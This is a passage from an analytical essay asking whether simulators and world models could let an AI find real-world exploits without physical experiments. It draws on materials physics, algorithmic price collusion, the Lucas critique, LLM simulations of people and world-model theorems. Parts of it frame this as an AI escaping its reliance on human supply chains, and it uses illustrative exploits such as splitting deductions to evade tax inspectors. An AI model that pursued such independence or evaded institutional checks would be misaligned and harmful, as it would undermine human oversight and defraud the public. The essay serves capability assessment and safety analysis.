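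Sokolsky grants that engineers sometimes work very quickly. A team designed and built the *Spirit of St. Louis*, which Charles Lindbergh flew across the Atlantic, in 60 days. But that team could draw on more than 20 years of aviation. The Wright brothers had much less to build on and took four years to produce a working aircraft. Mass production took another 23. LEDs took at least 30 years to get from the laboratory to ordinary lighting. Sokolsky predicts that an AI would need at least 30 years before it could stop relying on people for its supply chain.

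These dates are weak evidence for the 30-year figure. A commenter on Sokolsky's post objects that some inventions were delayed because nobody was under pressure to develop them, or because they had to wait for better materials. The dates also measure how long it took for a product to become cheap enough to sell widely. Simulation would reduce the number of experiments, and Sokolsky doesn't count those.

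In *sensor-actuator bandwidth is an undertheorized crux about takeoff dynamics*, Quinn (2026) complains that people still have no good way to compare how hard different sciences are. A programmer's tools report errors within milliseconds, while a physical test has to wait for someone to carry it out. An AI could therefore improve very quickly at software and still be slow at anything that needs a laboratory.

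### Known laws and unaffordable calculations

Computational physics provides a stronger argument for Sokolsky's side. Physicists know the laws that govern ordinary matter, but they still can't calculate many of its properties accurately.

In principle, the Schrödinger equation determines what the electrons in a material do. Every electron repels every other, so an exact solution has to cover all the possible combinations of their positions. One sodium atom and one chlorine atom, the smallest unit of table salt, have 28 electrons with three coordinates each. Even if each coordinate could take only ten values, the description would need $10^{84}$ numbers, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Each additional electron multiplies the count by a thousand.

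Physicists therefore use approximations. The most common is density functional theory, or DFT, which replaces the combinations of positions with a single map of how densely the electrons fill space. DFT would be exact if anyone knew the right formula for the one term that covers the electrons' quantum interactions. *Accurate and scalable exchange-correlation with deep learning* (Luise, Huang and colleagues, 2025) explains that the computing time for simpler versions of DFT grows with the cube of the system's size. The computing time for GW, a more accurate family of methods, usually grows with the fourth power. Suppose that a calculation for 100 electrons takes one minute with DFT and 100 minutes with GW. Larger systems would then take the following times.

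| Electrons | DFT | GW |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 minute | 100 minutes |
| 1,000 | 17 hours | 2 years |
| 10,000 | 2 years | 19,000 years |

Even methods that require a lot of computation make noticeable errors. A common test is the *band gap*, a range of energies that electrons in a material cannot have. It determines the colour of an LED and the light that a solar cell can absorb. In a 2006 comparison by Mark van Schilfgaarde and colleagues, a computationally demanding form of GW was off by about 7% for calcium oxide, 8% for diamond and 11% for zinc oxide.

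*Many-body perturbation theory vs. density functional theory* (Großmann, Thieme and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger test with newer methods. The best method had an average error of about 0.3 electronvolts (eV), compared with about 0.6 for the better of two leading DFT methods on the same 94 materials. For comparison, the band gap of silicon is about 1.1 eV. The project took several million processor-hours. The researchers ran the most accurate methods only on crystals with at most six atoms in the repeating unit, and the best one produced results for 101 of the 171 they tried.

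Some of that error probably comes from the experiments, and a good simulator can reveal when one was misinterpreted. The benchmark listed a band gap of 5.5 eV for beryllium selenide, but the simulation gave 3.98 eV. Großmann and colleagues found a later measurement of 3.8 eV and concluded that the original experimenters had measured a different gap.

A simulation can also be right by luck. For diamond, the same method gave a band gap of 5.64 eV, close to the measured 5.5, because two errors nearly cancelled. The calculation leaves out the vibration of the atoms, which makes the gap about 0.4 eV too large, but another approximation makes it too small. For copper chloride, the method gave 2.84 eV instead of about 3.4. Someone simulating a material that nobody has made can't easily tell whether the errors will cancel.

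All these calculations also describe perfect crystals. A real piece of silicon contains impurities and defects, and its band gap depends on its temperature. Unless someone has measured the piece's impurities, defects and temperature, even an exact solution of the equation would describe a slightly different object.

### Choosing designs that are easy to predict

The best reply to this argument is that a planner doesn't have to predict everything. The commenter on Sokolsky's post argues that an AI would avoid parts whose behaviour is hard to predict, even if that meant a larger design made of many simple pieces. The hardest calculations would then matter much less, because the planner needs only one design that works.

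Engineers already do something similar when they add a safety margin. If a simulator can predict the energy a step needs only to within 5%, the designer can supply 10% more than predicted, and the step will work despite the simulator's error.

However, a design that uses many simple parts has more ways to fail. If it has 20 new parts and each has an independent 95% chance of working as simulated, the design has only a 36% chance of working the first time. Giving every part a backup with the same independent chance raises this to 95%. But a backup helps only if it can work when the original fails, and both could fail if they rely on the same wrong rule in the simulator.

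Margins also limit what the planner can achieve. They suit a goal that many designs could reach, such as a bracket that must hold a certain weight. They are much less useful in a search for a superconductor that works at a higher temperature than any known one, because physicists can't yet predict such an extreme property reliably. A search for the highest predicted value also tends to pick materials whose performance the simulator overestimates.

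Inaccurate simulation is still valuable for screening, as physicists who stress the limits of their calculations readily accept. If three successively slower calculations each discard 90% of the remaining candidates, only ten out of 10,000 still have to be made and tested in experiments.

### What newer AI models change

Machine learning is now making these calculations more accurate and reducing the computation they need. Luise and colleagues at Microsoft trained a neural network called Skala to supply the unknown term in DFT, using about 400,000 highly accurate results from much slower methods. On a standard set of chemistry problems, Skala's weighted average error was 2.8 kilocalories per mole, lower than that of leading DFT methods that need more computation. Skala became more accurate as the researchers added training data.

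Chemists usually want energy errors below about 1 kilocalorie per mole. Small errors matter because the speed of a reaction depends exponentially on the energy it needs to start. At room temperature, an error of 1 kilocalorie per mole in that energy makes the predicted speed wrong by a factor of about 5, and an error of 2.8 makes it wrong by a factor of about 110. Luise and colleagues say that current screening often sends too many candidates to the laboratory, where a large fraction fail.

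*mlGW* (2026) describes a model that imitates GW. After training on 120,000 small molecules, it reproduced GW's corrections to two important energy levels with an average error of about 0.015 eV. That could make GW practical for much larger systems. But this error is measured against GW, not experiments. In the solids that Großmann and colleagues tested, even the best form of GW differed from the measured values by about 20 times as much.

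A model that agrees well with other calculations can still be wrong about real materials. *UniFFBench* (Mannan, Bihani and colleagues, 2025) tested six AI models that simulate how atoms move, using measurements of about 1,500 minerals. Two of the models failed on more than 85% of the minerals, either because the simulation broke down or because its predictions were more than 100% off. The more stable models still had density errors above the 2–3% that the researchers consider acceptable. Two newer models with far more training data never broke down, but their average density errors were 5.3% and 6.9%.

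There was no clear warning of the failures, and a model that did well at one task could do badly at another. The model ORB completed every simulation and predicted density comparatively well, but its stiffness errors were above 80%. Errors were larger for kinds of material that were rare in the training data.

More recent work makes the errors easier to recognise. In *Errors that matter*, Kellner, Hansen and colleagues (2026) combined several models and calibrated them against measurements of simple materials and molecules. Without any calibration on liquids, the combination predicted their density and structure as accurately as the best available calculation. The amount of disagreement between the models also indicated how far to trust each prediction, which a planner who wants predictable designs needs to know. However, disagreement badly underestimated the errors in Singh's walking-robot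 simulator, so the planner would have to check how well it indicates error for each new kind of material.

A simulator can also correctly predict that a material would be stable even if nobody knows how to make it. Discovered Materials' *Material Discovery Bench*, a 2026 test from a company that looks for new semiconductor materials, tested seven AI models on finding materials that conduct heat well but not electricity. All seven found candidates that passed the computer checks, averaging between 1.3 and 4.0 per run. Only one candidate, from GPT-5.6 Sol, had a plausible route for making it. The company is still trying to confirm the results in its laboratory.

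The start-up Periodic Labs has built its business on the view that experiments will remain necessary. Its launch statement, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *AI Scientists in the Lab* (2025), calls intelligence "necessary, but not sufficient". Its co-founder Liam Fedus, who helped create ChatGPT, argued in a podcast that even a superintelligence that had read everything and run simulations would be left with several possible answers, and would need an experiment to choose between them. The Chinese technology site 机器之心 summarised the podcast in *ChatGPT共同创造者Liam Fedus* (2026).

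Fedus has a commercial interest in laboratories, but also gives a reason for using them that doesn't depend on that interest. Published papers on materials omit important details and report almost no failures, so a model trained on them has the same weakness as a simulator of walking trained on recordings without falls. Periodic Labs runs its own experiments partly to collect data on the failures that papers leave out.

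On this evidence, simulation will sharply reduce the number of experiments a new technology needs, and a planner with modest aims may need only a few. The case for needing none is much weaker. Doing without experiments would require a goal that can be achieved with predictable parts, a simulator whose errors the planner can recognise, and a known way to build the result.

### Pricing algorithms that met new rivals

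In a market, a search can fail even when the simulator has all the economics right, because the other participants behave differently from the simulated ones. *Robust Algorithmic Collusion* (Eschenbaum, Mellgren and Zahn, 2021) demonstrates this with algorithms that learned to keep prices high. Competition authorities worry about such algorithms because sellers who *collude*, or coordinate to avoid competing on price, can overcharge customers, and antitrust law usually looks for an agreement between people.

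The experiment had two simulated sellers. In every round, each chose one of 20 prices after seeing both prices from the round before. Each seller used Q-learning, a simple method that keeps a table of how much profit to expect from each price in each situation and updates it after every round. The researchers measured the result with a collusion index,

$$M=\frac{\bar\pi-\pi^N}{\pi^C-\pi^N},$$

where $\bar\pi$ is the average profit, $\pi^N$ is the profit under ordinary competition and $\pi^C$ is the highest profit the two sellers could earn together. Competitive pricing gives 0 and perfect collusion gives 1.

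After training, the index was between 0.70 and 0.87. The algorithms had also learned to punish price cuts. When the researchers forced one seller to cut its price, the other cut its price too, and then both gradually returned to the high price.

Eschenbaum and colleagues then took sellers from different training runs and put them in the same market. Costs and demand were unchanged, and the training runs differed only in their random numbers. Collusion disappeared, and on average the sellers earned roughly the competitive profit. When the new rival also had different costs, the index fell by 72% on average.

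This happened because each pair had developed its own code. Two pairs could settle on the same high price but respond to a price cut with completely different sequences of prices. Sellers from different pairs couldn't interpret each other's responses, so neither could lead the other back to the high price. The collusion was a false loophole, even though the simulated customers behaved exactly like those in the test market.

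The sellers could recover a fairly high level of collusion by continuing to learn, but this took far too long. The original training had needed more than two million rounds on average, or nearly 230 years if sellers changed their prices once an hour. They could lose money for much of that time while they experimented.

The researchers made collusion carry over to new rivals with one change, letting each algorithm see only its own previous price. This prevented it from learning elaborate responses to one particular rival. Collusion then appeared in only some markets, mainly those with higher costs, but where it appeared, it was virtually the same with a new rival as with the old one. Eschenbaum and colleagues conclude that regulators should watch for firms that coordinate the design of their algorithms.

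Sellers can reach high prices without any information about each other. In *The Illusion of Collusion*, Douglas, Provost and Sundararajan (2026) studied algorithms that remember only their own choices and profits and don't know that they have a rival. Each algorithm chooses a high or a low price. Each earns $\beta$ if both choose high and $\gamma$ if both choose low. If they choose differently, the one with the lower price earns 1 and the other earns nothing, with $1>\beta>\gamma>0$.

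Suppose the rival chooses the high price with probability $p$, whatever the first seller does. The average profits are then

$$\text{low price: } p+(1-p)\gamma,\qquad \text{high price: } p\beta,$$

so the low price always earns more. But two identical algorithms with no randomness make the same choice in every round. Each then earns $\beta$ whenever it tries the high price and $\gamma$ whenever it tries the low one, so both learn to prefer the high price.

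Douglas and colleagues prove that such deterministic pairs always end up with high prices, while pairs that keep making some random choices never do in the long run. Algorithms that gradually stop experimenting sometimes end up with high prices. A searcher would therefore need to know what kind of algorithm the rival uses to predict the outcome, but would not need a detailed model of the rival.

Both experiments used small artificial markets. Dorner (2021) argues in *Algorithmic collusion* that such markets avoid many of the problems that learning algorithms face in real ones. Douglas and colleagues cite a study of real prices at German petrol stations by Stephanie Assad and others, which found that prices rose in markets with two competitors when both adopted pricing algorithms. This is consistent with learned collusion, but it doesn't show what the algorithms had learned or whether they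 had learned it in a simulator.

### The Lucas critique

An accurate model of today's market may become wrong when somebody acts on it. The economist Robert Lucas made this objection in 1976 to the models that governments used to choose economic policies. In older records, unemployment tended to be low when inflation was high, which suggested that a government could reduce unemployment by allowing more inflation. But once workers and firms expect higher inflation, they include it in their wages and prices, and the benefit for employment largely disappears.

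The *Lucas critique* is that people's past behaviour was partly a response to the rules at the time, so it is a poor guide to what they will do under different rules. For example, a world model trained on the records of a guarded vault that nobody has ever robbed may predict that nobody will rob it after the guards leave, even though the guards were the reason nobody had robbed it.

An exploit can change behaviour in the same way. A tax office may rarely check a certain deduction because few people claim it. If a search finds this gap and thousands of people use it, the office has a reason to start checking. The model was accurate until use of the exploit changed the office's behaviour. This change goes further than the price response in Mizuta's artificial market, where the traders reacted to each purchase but never changed their rules.

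In 2016, David McLean and Jeffrey Pontiff examined 97 patterns that academic papers had reported as predicting share returns. Compared with the original data, profits from trading on these patterns were 26% lower between the end of the period studied and publication, and 58% lower after publication.

The first figure is a rough upper limit on the share of the original profit that came from chance patterns found by searching old data. The larger fall after publication suggests that investors read the papers and traded on them, which removed part of the opportunity. But a substantial part of the profit remained, so adaptation doesn't always close a loophole completely.

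The Lucas critique matters more the longer an exploit must last. A one-shot exploit may succeed before anyone adjusts, but a scheme that has to work for years needs a simulator that also predicts how officials, competitors and lawmakers will respond once they notice it.

Many economists responded to Lucas by building models in which people have goals and expectations, so that their behaviour changes when the rules do. These models depend on assumptions about what people want and how well they plan. Language models may offer another way to predict how people will respond to new rules, because they have learned from a great deal of writing by and about people.

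### How accurately language models simulate people

In 2024 Joon Sung Park and colleagues tested whether a language model could simulate specific people. An AI interviewer talked to 1,052 Americans for about two hours each. The researchers then gave a language model each person's transcript and asked it to answer questions as that person would.

On a standard survey of social attitudes, the simulated people gave the same answers as the real ones about 69% of the time. When the real people retook the survey two weeks later, they repeated their own answers only 81% of the time. Park and colleagues therefore report an accuracy of 85%, relative to people's own consistency. Simulated people based only on demographic details reached 71% on the same scale. The results were weaker for games in which people divided or invested money, where the correlation was 0.66 after a similar adjustment.

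Luke Hewitt and colleagues, also in 2024, tested predictions about groups by asking GPT-4 to simulate the answers in 70 survey experiments, in which more than 100,000 Americans had read different messages or descriptions. Its predictions of the 476 effects had a correlation of 0.85 with the real ones and were about as accurate as human forecasters' or better. The correlation was 0.90 for unpublished experiments, whose results GPT-4 could not simply have remembered. But it tended to exaggerate effect sizes, and it did worse on a separate group of very large studies, some of which measured people's behavior as well as their answers.

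Newer work suggests that accuracy for groups doesn't carry over to individuals. In 2025 Tianyi Peng, Olivier Toubia and colleagues built simulated versions of real people from their answers to hundreds of earlier questions, then compared the simulated and real people's answers in 19 new studies. Across 164 outcomes, the correlation between a person's answer and their simulated version's averaged only about 0.2. The simulated people's answers also varied less than the real people's.

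Strategic behaviour is also hard to simulate. Yuan Gao and colleagues (2025) tested language models on a game in which two players each ask for an amount between 11 and 20. Each player receives that amount, plus a bonus of 20 for asking for exactly one less than the other. Playing well depends on guessing how far ahead the other player has thought. Almost none of the models and prompting methods they tried reproduced the spread of choices that people make.

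Larger models may not solve this by themselves. SimBench, which Tiancheng Hu and colleagues introduced in 2025, combines 20 datasets on human behaviour. The best model scored about 41 out of 100, where 0 is no better than treating all answers as equally likely. Scores rose with model size, but the training that teaches models to follow instructions improved predictions where most people agreed and made them worse where people disagreed.

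### Average accuracy and unusual responses

These accuracy figures are most relevant to exploits that depend on how most people respond. Choosing the advertisement that will sell the most, for example, requires only the average effect of each candidate, and Hewitt's results suggest that a simulator can often rank them correctly. But real trials of advertisements are already cheap, so their cost offers little protection for a simulator to remove.

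An exploit of an institution may instead depend on an unusual response. Suppose one inspector in 100 would approve a tax scheme. A simulator that always predicts rejection would be 99% accurate, but it would miss the only response that makes the scheme work.

The reduced variety that Peng and colleagues found is a particular problem here. Suppose inspectors' leniency follows a bell curve, and only those more than 2.5 standard deviations above the average, about one in 160, would approve a scheme. If the simulated inspectors have the same average but vary only 70% as much, about one in 5,600 will approve, which makes approval about 35 times too rare in the simulation.

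The opposite error creates false loopholes. If simulated officials are easier to persuade than real ones, as GPT-4's exaggerated effects suggest they might be, a search will find many arguments that work only in the simulation.

The people in these studies mostly had no reason to be suspicious, either. An inspector who has seen three identical strange tax returns may be suspicious of the fourth and warn colleagues. Predicting this requires data on how officials behave when they suspect a trick, and tax offices and banks have good reason to keep that data private.

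An assessor should therefore test how well a simulator of people predicts rare but real responses, such as the few approvals of a scheme that most inspectors rejected. These cases need to date from after the simulator was trained, and the assessor should mix them with ordinary rejections to check for false positives.

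## Deciding whether a good simulator amounts to understanding

Suppose a simulator of tax inspectors passed such a test and correctly predicted the few approvals. Some people would say it understands inspectors, and others that it has only absorbed a lot of records. This distinction is essential to the cost argument, in which a dangerous exploit can come only from understanding or from a cheap substitute for real trials. If a good enough simulator is a form of understanding, those two sources are the same.

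The understanding could belong to the people who built the simulator, to the simulator itself, or to the search that uses it. If the simulator is an exact copy, there may be no understanding in any of them. Anyone can copy the file that contains Q\*bert without knowing how the game works, and the search found its bug without that knowledge too. American Scientist's *Approximating Reality* (2023) makes a similar point about nature. Someone could in principle simulate ocean waves by tracking every molecule of water, but even a perfect replica would produce only correlations. To find out what causes the waves, a scientist would still need a simplified model that omits most of the detail.

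A hand-built simulator contains its authors' knowledge. Mizuta, for example, wrote the rules for how the artificial traders responded to prices, but not the manipulation that the search found. An author can therefore understand every part of an exploit before anyone understands how the parts work together.

World models are the disputed case because nobody writes their rules. If a world model correctly predicts what inspectors will do, whatever makes this possible must be in the trained network. The term "world model" does little to settle the dispute. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) points out that researchers use it for both video generators and learned simulators, and that even a policy can be seen as containing a model of the world.

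### Thought as a small-scale model

In *The Nature of Explanation* (1943), the psychologist Kenneth Craik proposed that the brain carries a small-scale model of the world and of its own possible actions. A person can try several actions in the model and then perform the best one. Craik compared this with how engineers tested a model of the liner *Queen Mary* in a tank because that was cheaper than building full-sized ships.

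On this view, thinking is a substitute for real trials that takes fewer resources, and a world model that spares an agent thousands of failures serves the same function.

*Towers and Trees* (Godfrey-Smith, 2018) describes the philosopher Daniel Dennett's "Tower of Generate and Test", which classifies creatures by how they adapt. Darwinian creatures, at the bottom, adapt only through mutation and natural selection. Skinnerian creatures also learn by trial and error during their lives. Popperian creatures can test an action internally before performing it. Dennett named them after Karl Popper, who said that this ability "permits our hypotheses to die in our stead" (Kerr, 2006). The Q\*bert search was Darwinian in this sense, while an agent that practises inside a world model is Popperian.

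However, Dennett's views do not straightforwardly support the claim that such an agent understands its world. He counted many ordinary animals as Popperian, thought that comprehension comes in degrees, and was best known in this debate for the phrase "competence without comprehension".

### Answering what-if questions

The philosopher of science James Woodward set a stricter standard in *Making Things Happen* (2003). To explain an outcome, one must be able to say what would have happened if things had been different. A falling barometer predicts a storm, but pushing the needle down won't cause one. Someone who knows only that the two go together can predict storms but can't say what pushing the needle would do.

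A world model can answer some questions of this kind, since it predicts the result of any action it is given. It can also combine conditions in new ways. *PAN 2* (2026) presents a general video model that simulates dropping an egg from various heights onto various surfaces, where it may break, bounce or stay whole. But a plausible video of a bouncing egg may not match what that egg would really do. *WhatIf* (2026) also notes that conventional world models predict what usually follows an action but "need not discover why".

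Learned simulators can't answer every what-if question, even with unlimited data. *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (2026) distinguishes asking what will happen if someone acts from asking what would have happened if they had acted differently. The second kind of question matters when a real trial fails and a searcher wants to know whether the plan was bad or just unlucky. *Counterfactual World Models* (2026) proves that a model of any size can't answer this kind of question on its own if it was trained only on what actually happened.

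The same paper offers an approximate remedy, which is to start from the observed outcome and add the difference between two predictions:

$$\text{observed outcome}+f(s,a')-f(s,a).$$

Here $f$ is the world model, $s$ is the starting state, $a$ is the action taken and $a'$ is the alternative. Suppose a boat steers straight ahead and an unseen current carries it 4 metres east. The model had predicted no sideways movement for going straight and 10 metres west for turning left. With the same current, turning left would therefore have taken the boat about 6 metres west.

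On four simulated systems, this correction raised a measure of accuracy from 38–46% to 86–96%, where 100% is perfect. It works when the action and the disturbance act as separate forces. A boat's steering doesn't change the current, but an inspector may have been strict because of the scheme itself, and then the correction could mislead.

Standard world models have another gap that matters for exploits. They have no input for a new law or inspection policy, so they can't predict the effect of one unless their records include such changes.

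### Agents that cope with changes

*Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proved that an agent that can cope with enough changes to its environment must have learned a causal model of that environment. A causal model specifies which things influence which others, and how strongly.

The proof works by watching when the agent changes its mind. Suppose an accountant gains $1 by filing a scheme if the inspector is lenient and loses $1 if the inspector is strict. Filing is worthwhile only if the chance of a lenient inspector is above 50%. Now suppose that the tax office assigns a lenient inspector with probability $q$ and otherwise chooses as usual. If $p$ is the usual chance of a lenient inspector, a perfect accountant starts to file when

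$$q+(1-q)\,p=0.5.$$

If the accountant starts at $q=0.375$, an observer can work out from the accountant's decisions alone that $p$ is 0.2. Richens and Everitt show that, with enough different changes, the same approach recovers the whole network of causes that affect the payoff.

The theorem needs several assumptions:

- The agent makes a decision that affects its payoff but not the environment.
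- The best decision depends on how the environment behaves.
- The agent does nearly as well as possible after a wide range of changes, which includes changes to things it can't observe. It knows what has changed but can't retrain.
- The environment is not one of a few finely tuned exceptions, in which a cause happens to have no effect on the average payoff.

The recovered model is exact if the agent always decides perfectly. If the agent makes small mistakes, the model's errors grow in proportion to them, and the model may miss weak causal links. Richens and Everitt conclude that there is "no robust control without 'understanding'", using "understanding" to mean a causal model of the system.

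The first assumption excludes most of the exploits that worry people. Mizuta's program made money because its purchases changed the price, and a tax scheme may change how inspectors behave. Richens and Everitt expected that others could remove this assumption, and *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (2026) cites a later paper that extends the result to decisions that affect outcomes by changing the environment.

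More basically, the theorem applies only to a system that keeps finding good strategies however its environment changes. An exploit has to work only once, under one set of conditions. Thompson's circuit depended on one chip and on the laboratory's temperature, so the theorem implies nothing about what the search had learned.

### Agents that reach many goals

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, varied the goal instead of the environment. Each goal is a sequence of up to $n$ sub-goals, and the agent's chance of completing it must be at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible chance. The environment has a finite number of states and fixed rules, and the agent can see the state fully. The agent can get from any state to any other, and it always makes the same choice in the same circumstances.

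The proof again asks the agent to choose. Imagine offering it two alternative goals, that at most $k$ of 100 identical returns pass or that more than $k$ do. A good agent will choose the more likely one. If it changes its choice when $k$ reaches about 20, a return must have roughly a 20% chance of passing. By asking many such questions, an observer can recover every transition probability $P$ with an error of at most

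$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

The table shows this limit for an agent whose chance of success is always at least 90% of the best possible.

| Sub-goals in the longest task | Limit on the error for a 50% event | Limit on the error for a 1% event |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 24 percentage points | 4.7 percentage points |
| 101 | 7.5 percentage points | 1.5 percentage points |
| 1,001 | 2.4 percentage points | 0.5 percentage points |
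| 10,001 | 0.7 percentage points | 0.1 percentage points |

An agent that handles 101 sub-goals must have learned a fair amount about common events, but it could treat a 1% event as impossible and still meet the theorem's conditions. The theorem is therefore weakest for rare responses, such as leniency from one inspector in a hundred, and an exploit may depend on such a response.

Richens and colleagues tested the method on an environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Their agents failed completely at some goals, which violated the theorem's conditions. The recovered models were still accurate on average, and they improved as the agents learned to handle longer tasks. Another theorem in the paper shows that an agent that optimizes only for the next step doesn't need a world model, because it has to identify the best action but doesn't have to estimate how likely that action is to succeed.

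*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that see only part of their environment. In every version, an agent "contains" a world model if someone could reconstruct the model from the agent's choices. Richens and colleagues say that the agent might not use the model to plan, and that they make no deeper claim about what the agent knows.

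For many goals, an agent also needs less knowledge than it would need to cope with changes. Suppose audits and complaints always rise in the same month. An agent can predict both and plan around them without learning which causes the other. It needs to know this only if someone changes one of them, for example by closing the complaints office.

These theorems imply that a company that decided not to build a simulator of banks or tax offices could still end up with one, because an agent capable enough to pursue many long-term goals in such a system would already contain one. This weakens one reassurance that the cost argument might offer. But the agent would still have to learn the simulator from data, and the theorems don't reduce the amount it needs.

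### Stored trials

The psychologist Donald Campbell gave the deflationary side its most general argument in 1960. He held that all gains in knowledge come from blind variation and selective retention, which means trying things without knowing which will work and keeping the ones that do. In his view, even a person who thinks a problem through is running blind trials on a mental substitute for the world, and anything that seems to guide those trials is a product of earlier blind trials.

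Ha and Schmidhuber's Doom experiment fits this description closely, since both the world model and the policy came from random trials. Some agents follow a gradient through a world model, but that gradient also comes from the trials the model learned from.

One objection is that people don't guess at random, since scientists propose hypotheses that fit what is already known. Stein and Lipton accept in *Where Guesses Come From* that heuristics direct much of this guessing, but reply that the heuristics themselves have an evolutionary history.

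That reply may be right, but it makes the argument less useful against AI. If Campbell is correct, human understanding also consists of what survived from earlier trials. His account explains where knowledge comes from, and it would apply equally to good and bad models. It also doesn't distinguish a record from a generalisation. The table in the simplest version of Dyna could return only what had already happened, while a good world model also predicts the results of actions that nobody has tried.

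The philosopher Johannes Lenhard described a middle position in *Surprised by a Nanowire* (2006). The title refers to a simulation in which physicists pulled a nickel tip away from a gold surface and the gold stretched into a wire a few atoms thick. They had programmed the forces between the atoms but had not expected the wire. Lenhard argues that repeatedly varying such a simulation gives researchers a feel for its behaviour and lets them control the result, even if they can't follow how the equations lead to it. He calls this a pragmatic form of understanding, and it is enough for someone who only wants an exploit to work.

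### Taxi routes and street maps

Experiments can show whether accurate predictions come with a coherent picture of the system. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained networks on turn-by-turn directions for trips through Manhattan, which their map represents as 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. The networks saw only a starting point, a destination and a list of turns such as "north" or "east", and had to predict the next turn.

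One network was trained on the shortest routes, another on nearly shortest routes that mimicked varying traffic, and a third on random routes. All three almost always predicted a legal turn, and the first found the true shortest route 97% of the time.

Vafa and colleagues then tested whether the networks treated two routes to the same intersection as equivalent, since the same onward routes to a given destination should be possible after either one. They also forced detours by occasionally replacing the network's chosen turn with another legal one. Finally, they tried to draw the map implied by the third network's directions. The result included streets running in impossible directions and flyovers that don't exist. They concluded that the networks were very far from recovering the real map.

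Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, partly reversed the verdict by looking inside these networks for a pattern of activity that corresponds to each intersection. In the third network, these patterns identified the taxi's position with at least 90% accuracy for 99.6% of intersections. The researchers also replaced the pattern for the current intersection with the pattern for one next to the destination. The network then chose the correct final turn in 93% of 200 test cases, compared with 8% when they inserted the pattern for a random intersection, so it contains a map and uses it to choose turns.

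The table combines the two studies. The score for equivalent routes runs from 0 to 1.

| Test | Shortest routes | Nearly shortest routes | Random wandering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal next turns | Almost 100% | Almost 100% | Almost 100% |
| Treats equivalent routes alike | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| Valid trips with 1% of turns replaced at random | 69% | 52% | 99% |
| Valid trips with 50% of turns replaced at random | 0% | 0% | 97% |
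| Intersections that Beckmann and colleagues could identify reliably | 12.7% | 17.1% | 99.6% |
| Street connections they could recover | 23.5% | 12.2% | 89.2% |

The first two networks support Vafa and colleagues' original conclusion, because they predict ordinary trips very well but show little sign of a map. The third network had more data than the others, but the second was the same size as the third and was trained on 31 million routes, so the kind of data probably explains much of the difference.

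This is bad news for a searcher who has only records of normal use, because an exploit is a kind of detour.

The third network's remaining errors show that having a map isn't enough either. Beckmann and colleagues found that the network stores thousands of intersections in overlapping patterns. Positions far from the destination on long trips were very rare in training, and there the signal for the current position weakens and the network can confuse one intersection with another. When the researchers strengthened the correct signal throughout each trip, the share of trips without an illegal turn rose from 91.5% to 97.3%.

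### Orbits and gravity

Johannes Kepler described the planets' orbits as ellipses in the early 1600s, and Isaac Newton later explained them with a law of gravity that also applies to tides and falling objects. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a network trained to predict orbits would also learn the law that explains them.

They trained it on ten million sequences of positions from simulated solar systems. Its predictions for new systems were nearly perfect. They then trained it a little further to predict the force on each planet, and searched for a formula that matched its answers. According to Newton, the force is proportional to $m_1m_2/r^2$, where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the masses and $r$ is the distance between them. For one sample of solar systems, the network's answers instead fitted

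$$F\propto\cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1)),$$

which is nonsense and doesn't even depend on distance. Four other samples gave four other wrong formulas. A comparison model that received the true masses, positions and speeds recovered the correct law every time.

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traced part of the failure to how the network received its data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, and the network had to learn which bins were next to each other. Liu and colleagues gave their networks ordinary numbers instead, and added noise during training so that small errors wouldn't build up.

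That improved the predictions but still didn't produce Newton's law. Liu and colleagues found that a network given the last 100 positions learned the dimensions of the ellipse and continued the curve, as Kepler would have. When they gave a network only the last two positions, they could read the gravitational force from its internal activity almost perfectly. With so little history, the network has to calculate the force, because the force determines how the motion changes from one moment to the next.

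The networks that fitted ellipses made better long-range predictions, because fitting to 100 positions averages out the noise. Training for accuracy can therefore favour describing orbits over explaining them, and someone who picked the most accurate of these networks would have the wrong one for studying gravity.

Liu and colleagues suspect that only the force-based network would predict well in situations unlike its training data, but they didn't test this. A sudden push from a passing asteroid would be a good test. The force-based network should still predict the planet's path, because the planet's new speed shows in its last two positions, while the other network would be fitting one ellipse to two different orbits. But both would probably fail if the sun's mass suddenly doubled, since every training example had the same sun. A network may therefore understand a planet's motion well enough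 to handle one change and not another.

### Predicting every step without seeing the reason

Some philosophers would say that even a perfect simulator doesn't understand its target. *Beyond World Models* (Gupta and Pruthi, 2025) discusses a thought experiment by Douglas Hofstadter in which a network of dominoes computes whether a number is prime. Someone enters the number by lining up that many dominoes. When the number is 641, one particular domino never falls.

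A simulator that tracks every domino will predict this correctly, but its tracking can explain the result only by the fact that none of the neighbouring dominoes fell, and so on back to the start. The real explanation is that 641 is prime. Gupta and Pruthi argue that no amount of tracking dominoes reveals this. They claim only that having a world model is not the same as understanding, not that AI can't understand things.

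They consider the reply that a world model could include "641 is prime" among the things it tracks. They answer that this makes the theory impossible to refute, because any missing kind of understanding could be added the same way. This is a fair complaint about a theory of understanding, but it matters less in practice, because researchers can test whether a trained network represents and uses primality by editing its internal activity, as Beckmann and colleagues did with intersections.

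Knowing why an exploit works also has practical value. A search might find that a payment through two particular countries avoids tax, and a simulator might confirm every step without showing why the scheme works. Someone who understands that it works because the two countries define a company's residence differently can look for the same mismatch between other countries without running another search.

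### Tests that separate the two views

An assessor can compare these views by changing the system and seeing what happens to the exploit. Suppose inspectors investigate any return with deductions above $10,000. A system discovers that an owner with $18,000 to deduct can split it between two companies that each claim $9,000.

To test whether the system still finds the exploit when a rule changes, the assessor tells it that the limit is now $8,000 but gives it no new records. A system that has only memorised a successful action will propose two claims of $9,000 again, while one that represents the role of the limit will propose three claims of $6,000.

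A system can pass without understanding, because anyone with an exact copy of the inspectors' software can edit the limit and run a blind search again. The assessor should also count the simulated runs. If the system needs as many as it did the first time, it has kept nothing useful from the first search.

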